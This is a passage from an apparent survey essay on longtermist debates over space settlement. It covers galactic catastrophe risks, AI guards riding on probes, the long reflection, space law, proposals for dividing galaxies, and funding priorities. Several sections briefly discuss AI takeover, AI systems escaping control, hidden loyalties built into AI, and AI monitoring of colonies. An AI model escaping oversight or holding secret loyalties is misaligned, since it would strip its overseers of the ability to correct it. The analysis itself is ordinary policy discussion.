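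These replies make a general war over territory seem unlikely, but they do not address every weapon Torres had in mind. The Milky Way calculation assumes that the attacker supplies all the energy, but someone who released a self-copying machine, or started a reaction that spread by itself, would need only enough energy to start the process.

### Dangers that grow with the number of settlements

Stone developed this concern in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025). A galactic existential risk is a danger that could destroy a civilisation spread over many star systems. One example is vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its most stable state, and a concentrated enough burst of energy might push a tiny region into a more stable one. That region would expand at the speed of light and tear apart all the matter it reached. Another is self-copying spacecraft that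 search the galaxy for signs of civilisation and destroy whatever they find.

Such dangers reverse the usual argument for spreading out, because any one of the settlements could destroy all the others. Suppose each star system has a one-in-a-billion chance per century of causing such a disaster. With a billion independent systems, the chance of at least one disaster in a century is:

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹) ≈ 63%

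Over ten centuries, the total risk rises above 99.99%. To keep it at 1% per century, the risk from each system would have to be a hundred times lower, at about one in 100 billion.

In a comment on Stone's post, Ord offered a simple model that combines this danger with the benefits of a refuge. Each century, each planet has a 10% chance of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying every planet. Survivors resettle any planets that fail, unless every planet fails in the same century. The table also gives the expected lifetime from Thorstad's formula, and that lifetime multiplied by the number of planets, ignoring the time that planets spend empty.

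| Planets | Risk to the whole civilisation per century | Expected lifetime in centuries | Planets × centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 1% | 99 | 198 |
| 6 | 0.0007% | 143,000 | 857,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 0.6 | 582,000 |

In this model, civilisation is safest with about six planets, and each planet beyond that adds more danger than protection. The total amount of life stops growing at around a million planet-centuries, because doubling the number of planets roughly halves how long they last. Going from a thousand planets to a million would therefore not increase the total. Halving the chance that each planet destroys all the others would roughly double it, so how long people survive would depend on how they settle space.

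Ord chose these numbers only to illustrate the argument, and the result depends on each planet making its own mistakes. He doubted that doubling the population of one well-governed star system would double the danger, because its government could restrain its most reckless citizens. Settlements could also be harmless if they had no people, little technology, or inhabitants who lived in virtual worlds and could not affect anything outside them.

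### How likely such disasters are

Stone guessed how likely it was that each danger is possible, and how likely it would be to end a galactic civilisation if it happened. Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, replied to each item. The table lists six of the ten dangers.

| Danger | Chance that it is possible | Chance that it would end a galactic civilisation | Finnveden's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
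| Self-copying machines | 100% | 75% | An advanced civilisation could probably find and destroy them |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% | People are less likely to be able to cause it, but it could still matter greatly |
| Superintelligent AI | 100% | 80% | Defenders probably have the advantage |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% | Defenders probably have the advantage |
| Social collapse or loss of value | 10% | 100% | A serious concern, but it need not spread from one place to all |
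| Strange matter, which might convert ordinary matter on contact | 20% | 80% | No firm view |

Stone and Finnveden disagreed most clearly about vacuum decay. Stone had based the 50% on a survey about whether such decay was possible in principle, but the respondents thought it much less likely that anyone could cause it. Stone argued that sufficiently advanced technology can do anything the laws of physics allow. Finnveden answered that physicists can describe a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, but nobody could build one, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms.

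The calculation for a billion star systems assumes that the danger is real. If there is only a 30% chance that anyone could ever cause vacuum decay, the chance of a disaster in the first century falls from 63% to 19%. The overall chance can never rise above 30%, however many systems people settle or however much time passes. Stone's claim that disaster is almost inevitable therefore holds only if at least one such danger exists and many independent groups can trigger it.

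Stone's follow-up, *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026), is more cautious. By then, Bentham's Bulldog had named the idea the vulnerable universe hypothesis. Stone put the chance that such dangers are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation between 20% and 70%, depending on the day. Stone had also come to think that defenders would have the advantage in space, after arguing the opposite in 2025. That advantage would make war and self-copying machines less worrying but would not protect against vacuum decay.

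The danger also depends on how independent the settlements are. If a billion star systems all ran the same AI, they would probably all cause a disaster or all avoid one, rather than each adding a separate chance of it. Stone therefore considers moral agreement one of the strongest reasons for optimism, because advanced civilisations would only have to agree not to risk destroying everyone. That requires much less agreement than the consensus about ideal futures that Moorhouse and MacAskill think unlikely. But accidents would still be possible, as would a deliberate attack by someone who thought destruction was the only way to end vast suffering.

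### Whether anyone could outrun a disaster

Jelle Donders suggested in the discussion of Stone's 2025 post that expansion might eventually make extinction impossible. Probes sent in opposite directions at almost the speed of light would move apart at almost twice that speed, so a disaster in one group might never reach the other.

Dan Keys replied that speeds do not add up this way. According to special relativity, two probes that each leave home at 70% of light speed move apart at about 94% of light speed from either probe's point of view, so a signal or a bubble of vacuum decay can still pass between them. The expansion of the universe would cut them off from each other only after about 20 billion years. Keys got this figure from an AI model, and Donders found it plausible.

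Donders accepted the correction. The survivors of vacuum decay might then live only in a thin shell of settlements at the edge of the expansion, with the destruction close behind. If settlers left home at 99% of light speed and a bubble started there a thousand years later, the bubble would catch up with them after another 99,000 years, or sooner if they stopped to build anything.

Distance would still give people time. A bubble that began at one edge of our galaxy would take about 100,000 years to reach the other edge and 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda. That is a long time for the people living there, but very short compared with the billions of years that make the future seem so valuable. Disasters elsewhere will stop threatening our group of galaxies only once the expansion of the universe has isolated it.

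### A superintelligent guard on every probe

Finnveden was optimistic partly because he expected people to solve the problem before they left. Very capable AI should arrive well before widespread interstellar settlement, and AI monitors could travel with the settlers. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops this idea, which an earlier scenario, *AI 2040*, mentioned briefly. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its people.

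Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI that enforced a few universal rules. The AI would keep enough power to defeat anyone in the new colony, monitor the construction of heavy industry and other advanced AI, and stop any probe from leaving without a copy of itself. It would need to be in the colony because punishment from another galaxy would take millions of years to arrive and would be impossible if the colony had already destroyed everything.

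The rules would limit wasteful races for unclaimed stars, prevent anyone from causing a galactic disaster, and stop colonies from creating suffering on an enormous scale. Defence dominance makes such suffering harder to stop, because outsiders could not invade a colony that tortured its inhabitants. Avi Parrack, who had long opposed strong space government for fear of tyranny, raised this problem in reply to Stone. If attackers have the advantage instead, colonies may destroy one another.

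Forethought also thinks the guards could help trade. Suppose people on Earth agree to create happy minds for a partner in Andromeda, who promises something in return. If the partner cheats, the people on Earth won't find out for more than 2 million years, and may keep their side of the bargain all that time. A guard in Andromeda could enforce the agreement from the start. The guards might also collect taxes for projects that benefit everyone, such as scientific research or defence against aliens.

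Forethought's own main objection is that the guards would be a form of lock-in. Rules too broad or too hard to change could prevent moral progress forever, while rules too narrow or too easy to change would let dangerous groups evade or rewrite them. Forethought wants people to reflect carefully before choosing the rules, even if that delays the first launches, and thinks the guards may be close to the least lock-in that can prevent catastrophe.

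The guards could receive updates from a legitimate authority, but distance would limit how much this helped. A vote among distant galaxies would take millions of years. If one colony discovered a new way to destroy the universe, its warning would reach the others no sooner than a vacuum bubble released on the same day. The original rules would therefore have to cover dangers not yet discovered, perhaps by restricting whole areas of physics, which would make it harder to keep the rules few and narrow.

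Forethought also worries that the guards would be a single point of failure. If they were all identical, one error could put every settled star system under the control of a faulty AI. Using different designs would avoid this but increase the chance that at least one had a flaw. If each design had an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw, using a single design would mean a 1% chance that every guard was faulty. Using 50 designs would mean about a 40% chance that at least one was faulty, but each faulty design would guard only 2% of the systems. Variety therefore protects well against guards that mistreat people, since most colonies would escape, but poorly against vacuum decay, since one unguarded colony could destroy them all.

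Some people would find constant surveillance intolerable even if the guards never made a mistake. Forethought suggests that the guards might switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had separated the galaxies, because a disaster in one could no longer spread to the others. Most of the people who ever live might be born after that point, and they would live without surveillance but also without protection from cruel rulers.

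Forethought would probably oppose the plan if nobody could guarantee that the guards would enforce only the agreed rules. It hopes that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that software does what its designers specified, could help provide that guarantee. Such a proof might work fairly well for a rule against launching probes without permission. It would be harder to rely on for a rule against cruelty, because the designers would first have to specify which minds can suffer, and a proof cannot show that their specification is right.

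## Waiting before settling space, and dividing its resources

Some longtermists want humanity to wait before settling space, because proving that software follows its rules helps little when people haven't yet worked out what the rules should be. Under this plan, people would first make civilisation safe, then think about what is worth doing with space, and only then do anything irreversible there. Both camps can support the plan because it puts survival first and gives the quality of settlement a great deal of attention before anyone leaves.

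### The long reflection and viatopia

Ord and MacAskill call the period of thought the long reflection. Its supporters differ widely on how long it should last. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, Hanson (2021) collected their suggestions, from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to the "thousands or millions of years" that the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in 2019. MacAskill suggested in 2018 that it might take a million years. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker quotes the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre in Oxford, which describes a civilisation that "dedicates itself to working out what is ultimately of value", perhaps with improved mental abilities, before making an irreversible decision such as whether to spread to the stars.

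The main reason for waiting is that nearly every society has made serious moral mistakes. *The Most Important Thing We'll Ever Do*, a forum post, argues that whoever reaches space first will probably make some too, and may spread them across the universe. Its author wants superintelligent AI philosophers to spend a long time on ethics first. They might also shorten the wait. If they did a thousand years' worth of human thinking each year, they would do 10,000 years' worth in a decade. But people would still have to trust the answers, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that everyone would reach the same answers, however long they thought. The reflection might end with people negotiating how to divide space instead of agreeing on how to use it.

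MacAskill now prefers the broader idea of viatopia. His *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) defines this as a halfway stage at which society is heading for one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. The long reflection is one form it could take. He contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which aims at a fixed ideal that later generations usually find appalling, and with solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which gives no guidance when many huge problems arrive together.

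The philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things people want whatever their other goals, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill proposes equivalents for a whole society, including material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that would help a society choose its direction, such as keeping many futures possible and letting better arguments win over time.

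He calls the list provisional, and parts of it are in tension. He wants a society that keeps its options open but is stable enough that nobody can easily overturn the arrangements that keep them open. It is hard to tell whether a society is on track for a destination that nobody can yet describe. The idea is most useful for ruling things out. For example, a society that had already launched probes with fixed instructions would have far fewer options left, whatever it later learned.

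### What a delay would cost

The expansion of the universe steadily carries galaxies out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated how quickly this happens. Light leaving Earth today can eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away, a region with about 20 billion galaxies. If we factor out the expansion, the radius of this region shrinks by about one light year per year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost each year is:

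3 / 16.5 billion ≈ 1 / 5.5 billion

Ord rounds the yearly loss of reachable galaxies to one part in 5 billion, the figure he also gives in *The Precipice*, where he rejects a "grand strategy of haste". A delay of 10,000 years would therefore put about one part in 500,000, or 0.0002%, out of reach. That is still more than 30,000 galaxies, since about three move out of reach every year.

The first row of the table comes from this calculation, and the other rows come from Ord's figures. The last column shows how much better people would have to use the remaining galaxies to make up for the loss, assuming value is proportional to the number of galaxies.

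| Delay | Reachable galaxies lost | Improvement needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 0.0002% | 0.0002% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 25% |
| 10 billion years | 80% | 400% |

Better engineering alone could make a long wait worthwhile. A probe that travels at 99.9% of light speed instead of 99% can reach about 2.7% more galaxies, which by Ord's figures would justify a delay of more than 100 million years. The proportions are almost the same for any speed above 2% of light speed.

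Ord's estimate assumes that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, which he notes is not settled. If the acceleration stopped, even less would probably be lost by waiting. Stars also burn while people wait, but a star like the Sun lasts about 10 billion years, so 10,000 years uses up only about a millionth of its life. Bostrom (2003) had already estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Ord's figures would justify an even longer delay, since it takes 50 million years for 1% of the reachable galaxies to be lost.

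### The risk of staying in one place

The serious drawback of waiting is that something might go wrong in the meantime. A commenter in the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* warned that if most dangers are local, a long reflection would force humanity to stay in one place when it could be spreading to other stars.

Even a small added risk of extinction matters far more than the galaxies lost by waiting. If waiting adds a 0.1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of extinction over 10,000 years is about 9.5%, an expected loss nearly 50,000 times as large as the loss from cosmic expansion. The two losses would be equal only if the added risk were about one in 50 million per century.

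Waiting could still be worthwhile, because the reflection might greatly improve what survivors do. Suppose people who settled space now would achieve 10% of the best feasible future, the top of MacAskill's range for F. The table shows how much they would have to achieve after waiting to justify the delay.

| Added risk per century | F needed after 100 years | F needed after 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
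| 0.01% | 10.001% | 10.1% |
| 0.1% | 10.01% | 11.1% |
| 1% | 10.1% | 27% |

On these assumptions, a wait of one century is easy to justify. A wait of 10,000 years is justified only if the world is very safe or reflection does a great deal of good. The long wait is harder to justify for someone who thinks F is already 50%, because no possible improvement could make up for a risk of 1% per century over that time.

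Waiting adds risk only from dangers that settlement would have removed. A hostile AI might follow colonists anyway, so it adds little to this risk, and settling many star systems may create dangers of its own. Ord's plan also starts the reflection only after humanity has reduced existential risk to a very low level. This exposes the plan to a different complaint from the forum discussion, that a reflection lasting centuries would start too late to help with the dangers that come before it. If AI settles most of the important questions in the next few decades, conclusions reached in 2500 may not matter.

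While waiting, people could forbid launches to other stars but still allow self-sufficient colonies on Mars or in orbit. Such colonies would use a tiny fraction of the solar system's resources and would offer whatever protection a refuge can against a pandemic.

### Whether anyone could make everyone wait

Hanson's main objection is political. Over a few decades, many small choices can add up to changes so broad that they are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing all such change for centuries would take much stronger control than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and Hanson would call this control "world government". People would also get used to a static world in which everyone debated values. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going, and the regime might last forever.

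Some readers in the forum discussion found this less alarming than Hanson did. One noted that most of human history was extremely static compared with the last two centuries, so people might adapt well to slow change. Another thought a long reflection could allow very many changes that were hard to reverse, as long as it ruled out those that were impossible to reverse even in principle. Someone replied that, with enough resources and coordination, perhaps only total extinction is irreversible.

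The second reader's distinction is clearer for space than for most things. A new religion or a shrinking population can be reversed, though with great difficulty, but nobody can recall a probe that travels at almost light speed and ignores messages. Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few limited areas for limited times, and a pause on launches beyond the solar system is much closer to that than to freezing society. His objection is strong against a period of reflection that stops all change for 10,000 years, but weaker against one that only keeps probes within the solar system.

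Even a narrow pause would tempt people to cheat, because whoever launches early may keep what they reach if territory in space is easy to hold. Suppose ten powers can launch, and each has a 1% chance per century of breaking the agreement. The pause then has about a 90% chance of lasting one century, but only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting 10,000 years. An agreement might therefore be enough for a short wait, but a very long one would need an authority that could stop everyone, which raises Hanson's fear again.

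The temptation also depends on when the rewards arrive. A commenter argued that nobody can hold back a technology that offers strong selfish benefits soon, such as treatments for ageing, but that delay is more feasible for technologies that are expensive and offer no clear personal benefit. A galaxy millions of light years away fits that second description fairly well, at least for people who don't expect to live long enough to benefit from it. Asteroids and sunlight in our own solar system don't fit it, because a company or country could use them within years to outgrow its rivals.

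In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill argues that rival powers could restrain each other if each could see what the other was doing, because neither would gain much from a brief head start before the other responded. He applies this to power stations and factories on Earth, then extends it to agreements not to seize space resources. The argument works best for large projects, since it might be possible to hide a one-kilogram probe but not a fleet of solar collectors.

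### What present law allows

The main law on the subject is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which has 110 parties, including every country able to launch spacecraft. Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, notes that the treaty applies to all regions of space, although interstellar travel was a remote prospect when diplomats wrote it. Article II bars countries from making any part of space their national territory, whether by declaring it theirs, occupying it or using it. A country may still land on a planet, build there and perhaps mine it.

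The treaty also makes governments responsible for private companies. They must authorise and continuously supervise what their companies do in space, though nobody has established what continuous supervision would mean for a probe on its way to another star. Countries keep jurisdiction over the objects and people they send. Ownership extends to objects built on another world, so a company whose self-copying machines covered a planet with factories could own all the factories without owning the planet.

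It is much less clear what private operators may take. The Federation of American Scientists' *One Small Step Memo* (2023) warned that current multilateral agreements do not settle whether these operators can claim territory for their use or own what they extract. It also pointed out that countries register satellites and other orbiting spacecraft, but not equipment meant for the surface of another world. In the memo's worst case, competition with China and Russia for resources turns into military conflict.

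The US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 entitles US citizens to own and sell resources they obtain from asteroids and other bodies in space, subject to the country's international obligations. It also disclaims any US sovereignty over the bodies themselves. The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States and partner countries first signed in 2020, take the similar position that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation.

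This separation of resources from territory makes sense for a small mine on the Moon, but less so for a company that takes an entire asteroid apart, because owning everything extracted amounts to owning the asteroid. Someone could also surround the Sun with solar collectors and use nearly all its light without claiming any territory.

Most scholars consider the Moon Agreement of 1979, a stricter treaty, a failure. It would have made space the "common heritage of mankind" and put a new international authority in charge of sharing its benefits, but only a handful of countries ratified it, none of them able to launch spacecraft. Recent policy has moved in the opposite direction. Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026) attributes SpaceX's dominance to a long US campaign to deregulate space. The company listed its shares in June 2026, as Elon Musk announced plans for 100,000 more satellites.

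### Proposals for delay

*How to make the future better* describes several ways to postpone large-scale extraction and settlement. Countries could ban ownership of certain kinds or amounts of space resources, or require international approval before anyone uses them. The rules could cover launches into orbit, resources elsewhere in the solar system, or only what lies beyond it. MacAskill expects little progress while the relevant governments and companies consider rapid expansion in the next 10 to 30 years almost impossible. He thinks convincing experts in space law that it could happen would be a useful first step.

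Their scepticism might make a conditional agreement easier to sign. MacAskill suggests rules that would take effect only if an intelligence explosion began, or once the space economy reached 1% of Earth's. A government that expects neither event gives up nothing by agreeing. The second trigger needs a careful definition, because the space industry was already worth about $469 billion in 2021, around half a percent of the world economy, and much of that came from satellite services for people on Earth. A trigger based on mining and manufacturing in space would be closer to what MacAskill fears.

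The trigger might also leave countries little time to negotiate the rules. If industry in space doubled every year while Earth's economy didn't grow, it would go from 1% of the size of Earth's economy to 100% in less than seven years. Countries would therefore need to agree on the rules in advance.

MacAskill also proposes a clause in new space laws and treaties that would make travel beyond the solar system, or any claim to resources there, conditional on international agreement. A weaker version would allow such travel if inspectors could verify that its purpose was scientific. MacAskill thinks an advocate might get the clause included without much resistance. But governments that gave it little thought when they signed might abandon it once the stars seemed valuable.

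A commenter on *Space governance problem profile* thought US policy was a more practical target than broad international agreements. If the United States comes to control around 99% of launch capacity, a single condition on its launch licences could delay settlement by nearly everyone. But one government would then decide when to stop waiting.

MacAskill also wants new agreements to expire unless their members renew them. His model is Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founders began with interim agreements. Negotiations on permanent agreements started five years later, and those took effect four years after that. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join, because they were not accepting American terms forever. Thomas Jefferson went further and argued that every law should expire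 after 19 years, so that no generation could bind the next.

For an age of fast AI, MacAskill suggests that agreements could expire after a set amount of computation instead of a set number of years, so that people wouldn't have to wait 20 years to revise a rule that became obsolete in two. But expiry could also leave some countries worse off. Intelsat's members were still roughly the same countries when they met again. If one country's space economy grew a thousandfold before an agreement expired, the others would have little to bargain with, and the new terms could be worse for them than the old.

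### The dispute over AI 2040

People who waited to settle space would eventually have to decide who gets what. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, includes a plan for this. In the main scenario, which describes what the group thinks should happen, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. An epilogue and a supplement on space governance cover what comes afterwards. The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group left this material out of the main scenario because it feared that auctions of galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

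The plan would give many people claims to resources in space, which they could sell after a waiting period. An AI enforcer on each probe would protect the owners. The supplement also discusses releasing the resources in stages: 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on. A concern in the supplement is that if people expected bargaining power to decide the division, they would spend the intelligence explosion competing for position instead of cooperating to reduce risk.

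*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a forum post from the same month, objects that sales would turn the wealth people happen to hold when advanced AI arrives into permanent ownership of the cosmos. The rich could use their assets on Earth to buy other people's galaxies. The post compares this to Russia after the Soviet Union, where citizens received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled the companies.

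The author thinks the inequality would matter even if everyone was rich by today's standards. Luxuries soon stop adding much to a person's life, but someone who runs on a computer could use energy to go on living. An owner of 1,000 galaxies might therefore live about 1,000 times as long as an owner of one. The prospect of a division could also do harm now, by encouraging people to grab what they can beforehand and to oppose any safety measure that delays them. The author still ranks the scenario overall among the best 5% of realistic futures.

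The proposed remedy is to give everyone a share that they cannot sell, pledge or lease long-term, just as people cannot sell themselves into slavery. With 20 billion galaxies and 8 billion people, an equal share would be 2.5 galaxies. This would prevent the Russian outcome, but also the trades that give Moorhouse and MacAskill much of their hope. If 1% of people wanted to fill distant galaxies with good lives and everyone else cared only about the Milky Way, that minority would still get only 1% of the galaxies.

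The author expects nearly everyone to find some use for a share, even if they only mine it and send the output home. But most galaxies are too far away for anything sent back ever to reach Earth. Fixed-term leases might be a better compromise, because they would let people with different values trade without anyone giving up a galaxy permanently.

Staged release reduces the damage from a bad first division, because later generations could change the rules for whatever remained. Very little would be lost if the stages stayed short. But if each wait were ten times as long as the one before, the tenth share would become available only after 10 billion years. By Ord's figures, this schedule would lose about 10% of all reachable galaxies, nearly all of it from the last two shares. Releasing all the remaining shares after 10 million years would cut the loss to less than 0.1%.

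The post favors releasing resources by distance, starting with everything within 1,000 light years. Each further shell, also 1,000 light years thick, would be left to a later competition or civic process. This would leave almost the whole universe for future decisions. But Andromeda would have to wait until about the 2,500th round, and the most distant galaxies would come last even though they are the first to slip out of reach. Commenters saw a more immediate problem, which was that people could win later rounds by copying themselves. The author suggested counting all copies of a person as one.

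Others think the argument is premature. *On Owning Galaxies* ridicules the idea that shares in an AI company will one day buy moons and galaxies, and attributes it to a lack of imagination about what superintelligence would change. A commenter argued that present institutions might survive, because the head of an AI company would struggle to make its systems secretly loyal without other staff finding out. Another replied that Stalin took over the Soviet Union largely by appointing loyal people to important positions, and that the staff might go along. Nothing in the supplement will matter if property rights collapse, but if they survive, the first rules about selling galaxies could last for billions of years.

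*Carving up the future* warns against dividing territory too early, using the example of Spain and Portugal. They agreed to split the Americas between them within 15 months of Columbus's return in 1493, when they had no maps and Columbus still believed he had reached Asia. Brazilians speak Portuguese as a result. The post still argues that people should start drafting principles now, because leaders who have to negotiate in a hurry may borrow whatever text already exists. The first Geneva Convention, for example, grew out of a book by a Swiss businessman who had seen the aftermath of a battle.

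The author would begin with outcomes that almost everyone wants to rule out, such as immortal sadistic dictators and minds designed to lie about whether they are suffering. Even bans on these may be hard to write into law. A reader's comment on *AI 2040* quotes the supplement as saying that advanced AI might need "non-trivial reflection" to define the limits of a ban on torture and slavery.

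## What each weighting implies for research priorities

Anyone who spends time drafting rules for dividing galaxies has less time to prevent pandemics or make AI safer. How people should divide their time and money depends partly on whether survival or the quality of the future matters more, and partly on what they could achieve by working on each.

### The work each side favours

People who put survival first want to prevent events that could kill everyone. They can guard against pandemics by stockpiling protective equipment, developing ultraviolet lamps that disinfect rooms, and building bunkers. MacAskill points out that a single company, foundation or government can do any of these without persuading others. Survival-first donors also fund work to prevent AI takeover, though this counts as survival work only if a civilisation run by AI would have little value. Someone who follows Bostrom's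 rule would also try to prevent any permanent regime bad enough to be an existential catastrophe.

People who put the quality of the future first have a longer and less settled list of research priorities. *How to make the future better* begins with preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. Leaders could make AI systems loyal to them personally, developers could build in hidden loyalties, or a few people could have sole access to the best systems for strategy, hacking and weapons design. MacAskill proposes training AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, testing them for hidden loyalties, and buying military AI from several suppliers. He also wants more AI companies to hire staff to work on AI welfare, as Anthropic has done, and people to start discussing whether AI systems should be able to own property or vote.

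The weighting also affects research on AI. If the only aim is to prevent a takeover, it may be enough to build systems that accept correction or cannot do much harm. Someone who also cares about the quality of the future has more reason to give AI good values, because leaders may rely on its advice and because it would decide what happened next if it escaped control. MacAskill accepts that these aims can conflict, since an AI that acts on its own moral judgement may be harder to correct.

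People who fear that settling space will multiply suffering favour AI alignment and protections for digital minds, and see less reason to work on pandemics. The table shows how much each kind of work helps both humanity's survival and the quality of its future.

| Work | Effect on survival | Effect on the quality of the future | Serves both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic defence | Large | Some, by preventing smaller disasters that could destroy democracies | Partly |
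| Refuges | Some | Little | No |
| Preventing AI takeover | Large, unless AI successors count as survivors | Large | Yes |
| Preventing AI-enabled seizures of power | Some, since a dictator might hand control to AI | Large | Yes |
| Protecting digital minds | Uncertain: good treatment gives AI less reason to rebel, but early rights may make it harder to control | Large | Partly |
| Space governance | Some, if it prevents an arms race in orbit | Large, if early decisions last | Partly |
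| Slowing AI development | Large | Large | Yes |

Some people think the debate has little practical value. *jackva's quick takes* called the debate week strange and possibly counterproductive, because few projects predictably serve one aim and not the other, and because discussing such trade-offs in public could alienate potential allies. Hutchinson agrees that many actions help with both, such as pausing AI development and protecting whistleblowers at AI companies. But she thinks someone mainly worried about extinction should focus more on engineered diseases and misaligned AI than on people misusing AI, because people who seize power usually have a use for other people.

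Survival and quality also conflict in a few important cases. A single international project to build superintelligence might be safer than a race between rivals, but it would put enormous power in one place. Limiting the use of AI systems could stop them from conspiring against people, but it could also deprive governments of good advice when they most need it. MacAskill thinks that concern for the quality of the future makes both measures look worse.

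### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Longtermists often compare problems by multiplying three factors:

Good done per extra dollar = scale × tractability × neglectedness

Scale is the good done by solving 1% of a problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar increases those resources, so it is high when people spend little on the problem.

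If S is 80% and F is 10%, flourishing has 36 times the scale of survival. MacAskill guesses that it is 10 to 100 times as neglected. At the lower figure, scale and neglectedness together favour flourishing by a factor of 360. Survival work is the better use of a dollar only if flourishing is less than 1/360 as tractable as survival. The table gives the break-even point for other beliefs.

| S | F | Scale of flourishing relative to survival | Break-even tractability if 10 times as neglected | If 100 times as neglected |
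|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 36 | 1/360 | 1/3,600 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 4 | 1/40 | 1/400 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1/2.5 | 1/25 |

MacAskill guesses that flourishing is between a tenth and a hundredth as tractable as survival. In the top row, flourishing takes priority throughout that range. In the middle row, if flourishing is 10 times as neglected, it takes priority at a tenth but not at a hundredth. In the bottom row, with the same neglectedness, survival takes priority throughout the range. The case for moving money to flourishing therefore depends heavily on F being low.

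With S at 80% and F at 10%, MacAskill's guesses imply that an extra dollar spent on flourishing is between 3.6 and 360 times as valuable as one spent on survival. He nevertheless concludes only that the two are at least roughly comparable in priority, and he recommends spending on both. This caution seems sensible because all three factors are rough guesses, and their errors multiply.

The framework also favours splitting the money. If each doubling of resources solves about the same amount of a problem, as is usually assumed, the best way to divide a fixed budget is in proportion to scale times tractability. If flourishing has 36 times the scale of survival and a hundredth of the tractability, it should get about 26% of the money. At a tenth of the tractability, it should get about 78%. If flourishing is really 10 to 100 times as neglected as survival, it now gets between 1% and 9%, which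 is too little in either case. But with F at 50% and a hundredth of the tractability, it should get only about 4%.

MacAskill doubts that tractability often varies enough to reverse the ranking. Suppose doubling the money spent on a typical problem solves 10% of it. For a problem a tenth as tractable, the same progress would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the original amount. A problem ten times as tractable would be almost solved after one doubling, and few large, neglected problems are that easy. He concludes that most problems that seem tractable at all differ in tractability by a factor of no more than about 100.

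This argument is weaker when nobody knows which changes would be improvements. Suppose a project to improve the future does as much good as a survival project when it works, and equal harm when it backfires. If it has a 55% chance of working, its expected benefit is a tenth of the survival project's. That fraction falls to 1/360 only when the chance of working drops to about 50.14%. On these numbers, someone whose confidence is barely above 50% should still choose flourishing. Many people would rather doubt the estimate of F than act on so little confidence.

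### How much of the gap depends on space

The factor of 36 covers everything that could make the future better, so it does not by itself favour space governance. Nearly all the resources anyone will ever use are in space, but many of the decisions about how to use them may concern other issues. Whoever controlled the most powerful AI could also control those resources, so preventing a coup on Earth might do more to improve how distant galaxies are used than any change in space law. Even a perfectly fair division of those galaxies would achieve little if their owners mistreated digital minds.

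Other things being equal, space governance matters more than all the risks to survival only if better decisions about space could close more than 1/36, or about 3%, of the gap between the expected future and the best feasible one. Even that small fraction could be hard to reach, because good decisions about space may achieve little unless other things also go well.

In Moorhouse and MacAskill's multiplicative model, suppose F is the product of four scores, for who holds power, what AI systems value, how people treat digital minds, and how they divide space. If the scores are equal and F is 10%, each is about 0.56. Raising only the space score to 1 would increase F to about 18%, closing about 9% of the gap between F and 100% rather than a quarter of it. If S, the chance of survival, is 80%, this would gain about three times as much as removing every risk to survival. But raising any of the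 other three scores by the same amount would gain just as much, so the model gives no reason to start with space.

Jordan Stone, who guesses that the contest for the Sun's energy decides about 30% of the long-term future, would probably put the fraction higher. On that view, people working on space governance should address the solar system before the ownership of galaxies.

### Whether to leave the problem to later AI

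The main practical argument against working on space governance now is that AI will soon be able to do it better. Decisions about other star systems will probably come later in an intelligence explosion than the dangers of takeover and engineered disease. By then, AI systems could put far more thought into the subject than people can today. A hostile AI would ignore human treaties, and a helpful superintelligence might redo years of human analysis within days. MacAskill adds that the effects of early action on later problems are harder to predict. He accepts that the value of work on such problems must often be heavily discounted, but thinks its expected value can still be very high after a 90% discount.

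The table applies that discount to space governance. It assumes that flourishing has 36 times the scale of survival and that work on flourishing is normally a tenth as tractable as work on survival. The discount lowers that tenth to a hundredth for space. Each figure is the good done by a dollar spent on space governance divided by the good done by a dollar spent on survival, so any number above 1 favours space governance.

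| Share of the gap that decisions about space could close | If space governance is 10 times as neglected as survival | If it is 100 times as neglected |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 9% | 0.3 | 3.2 |
| 30% | 1.1 | 11 |

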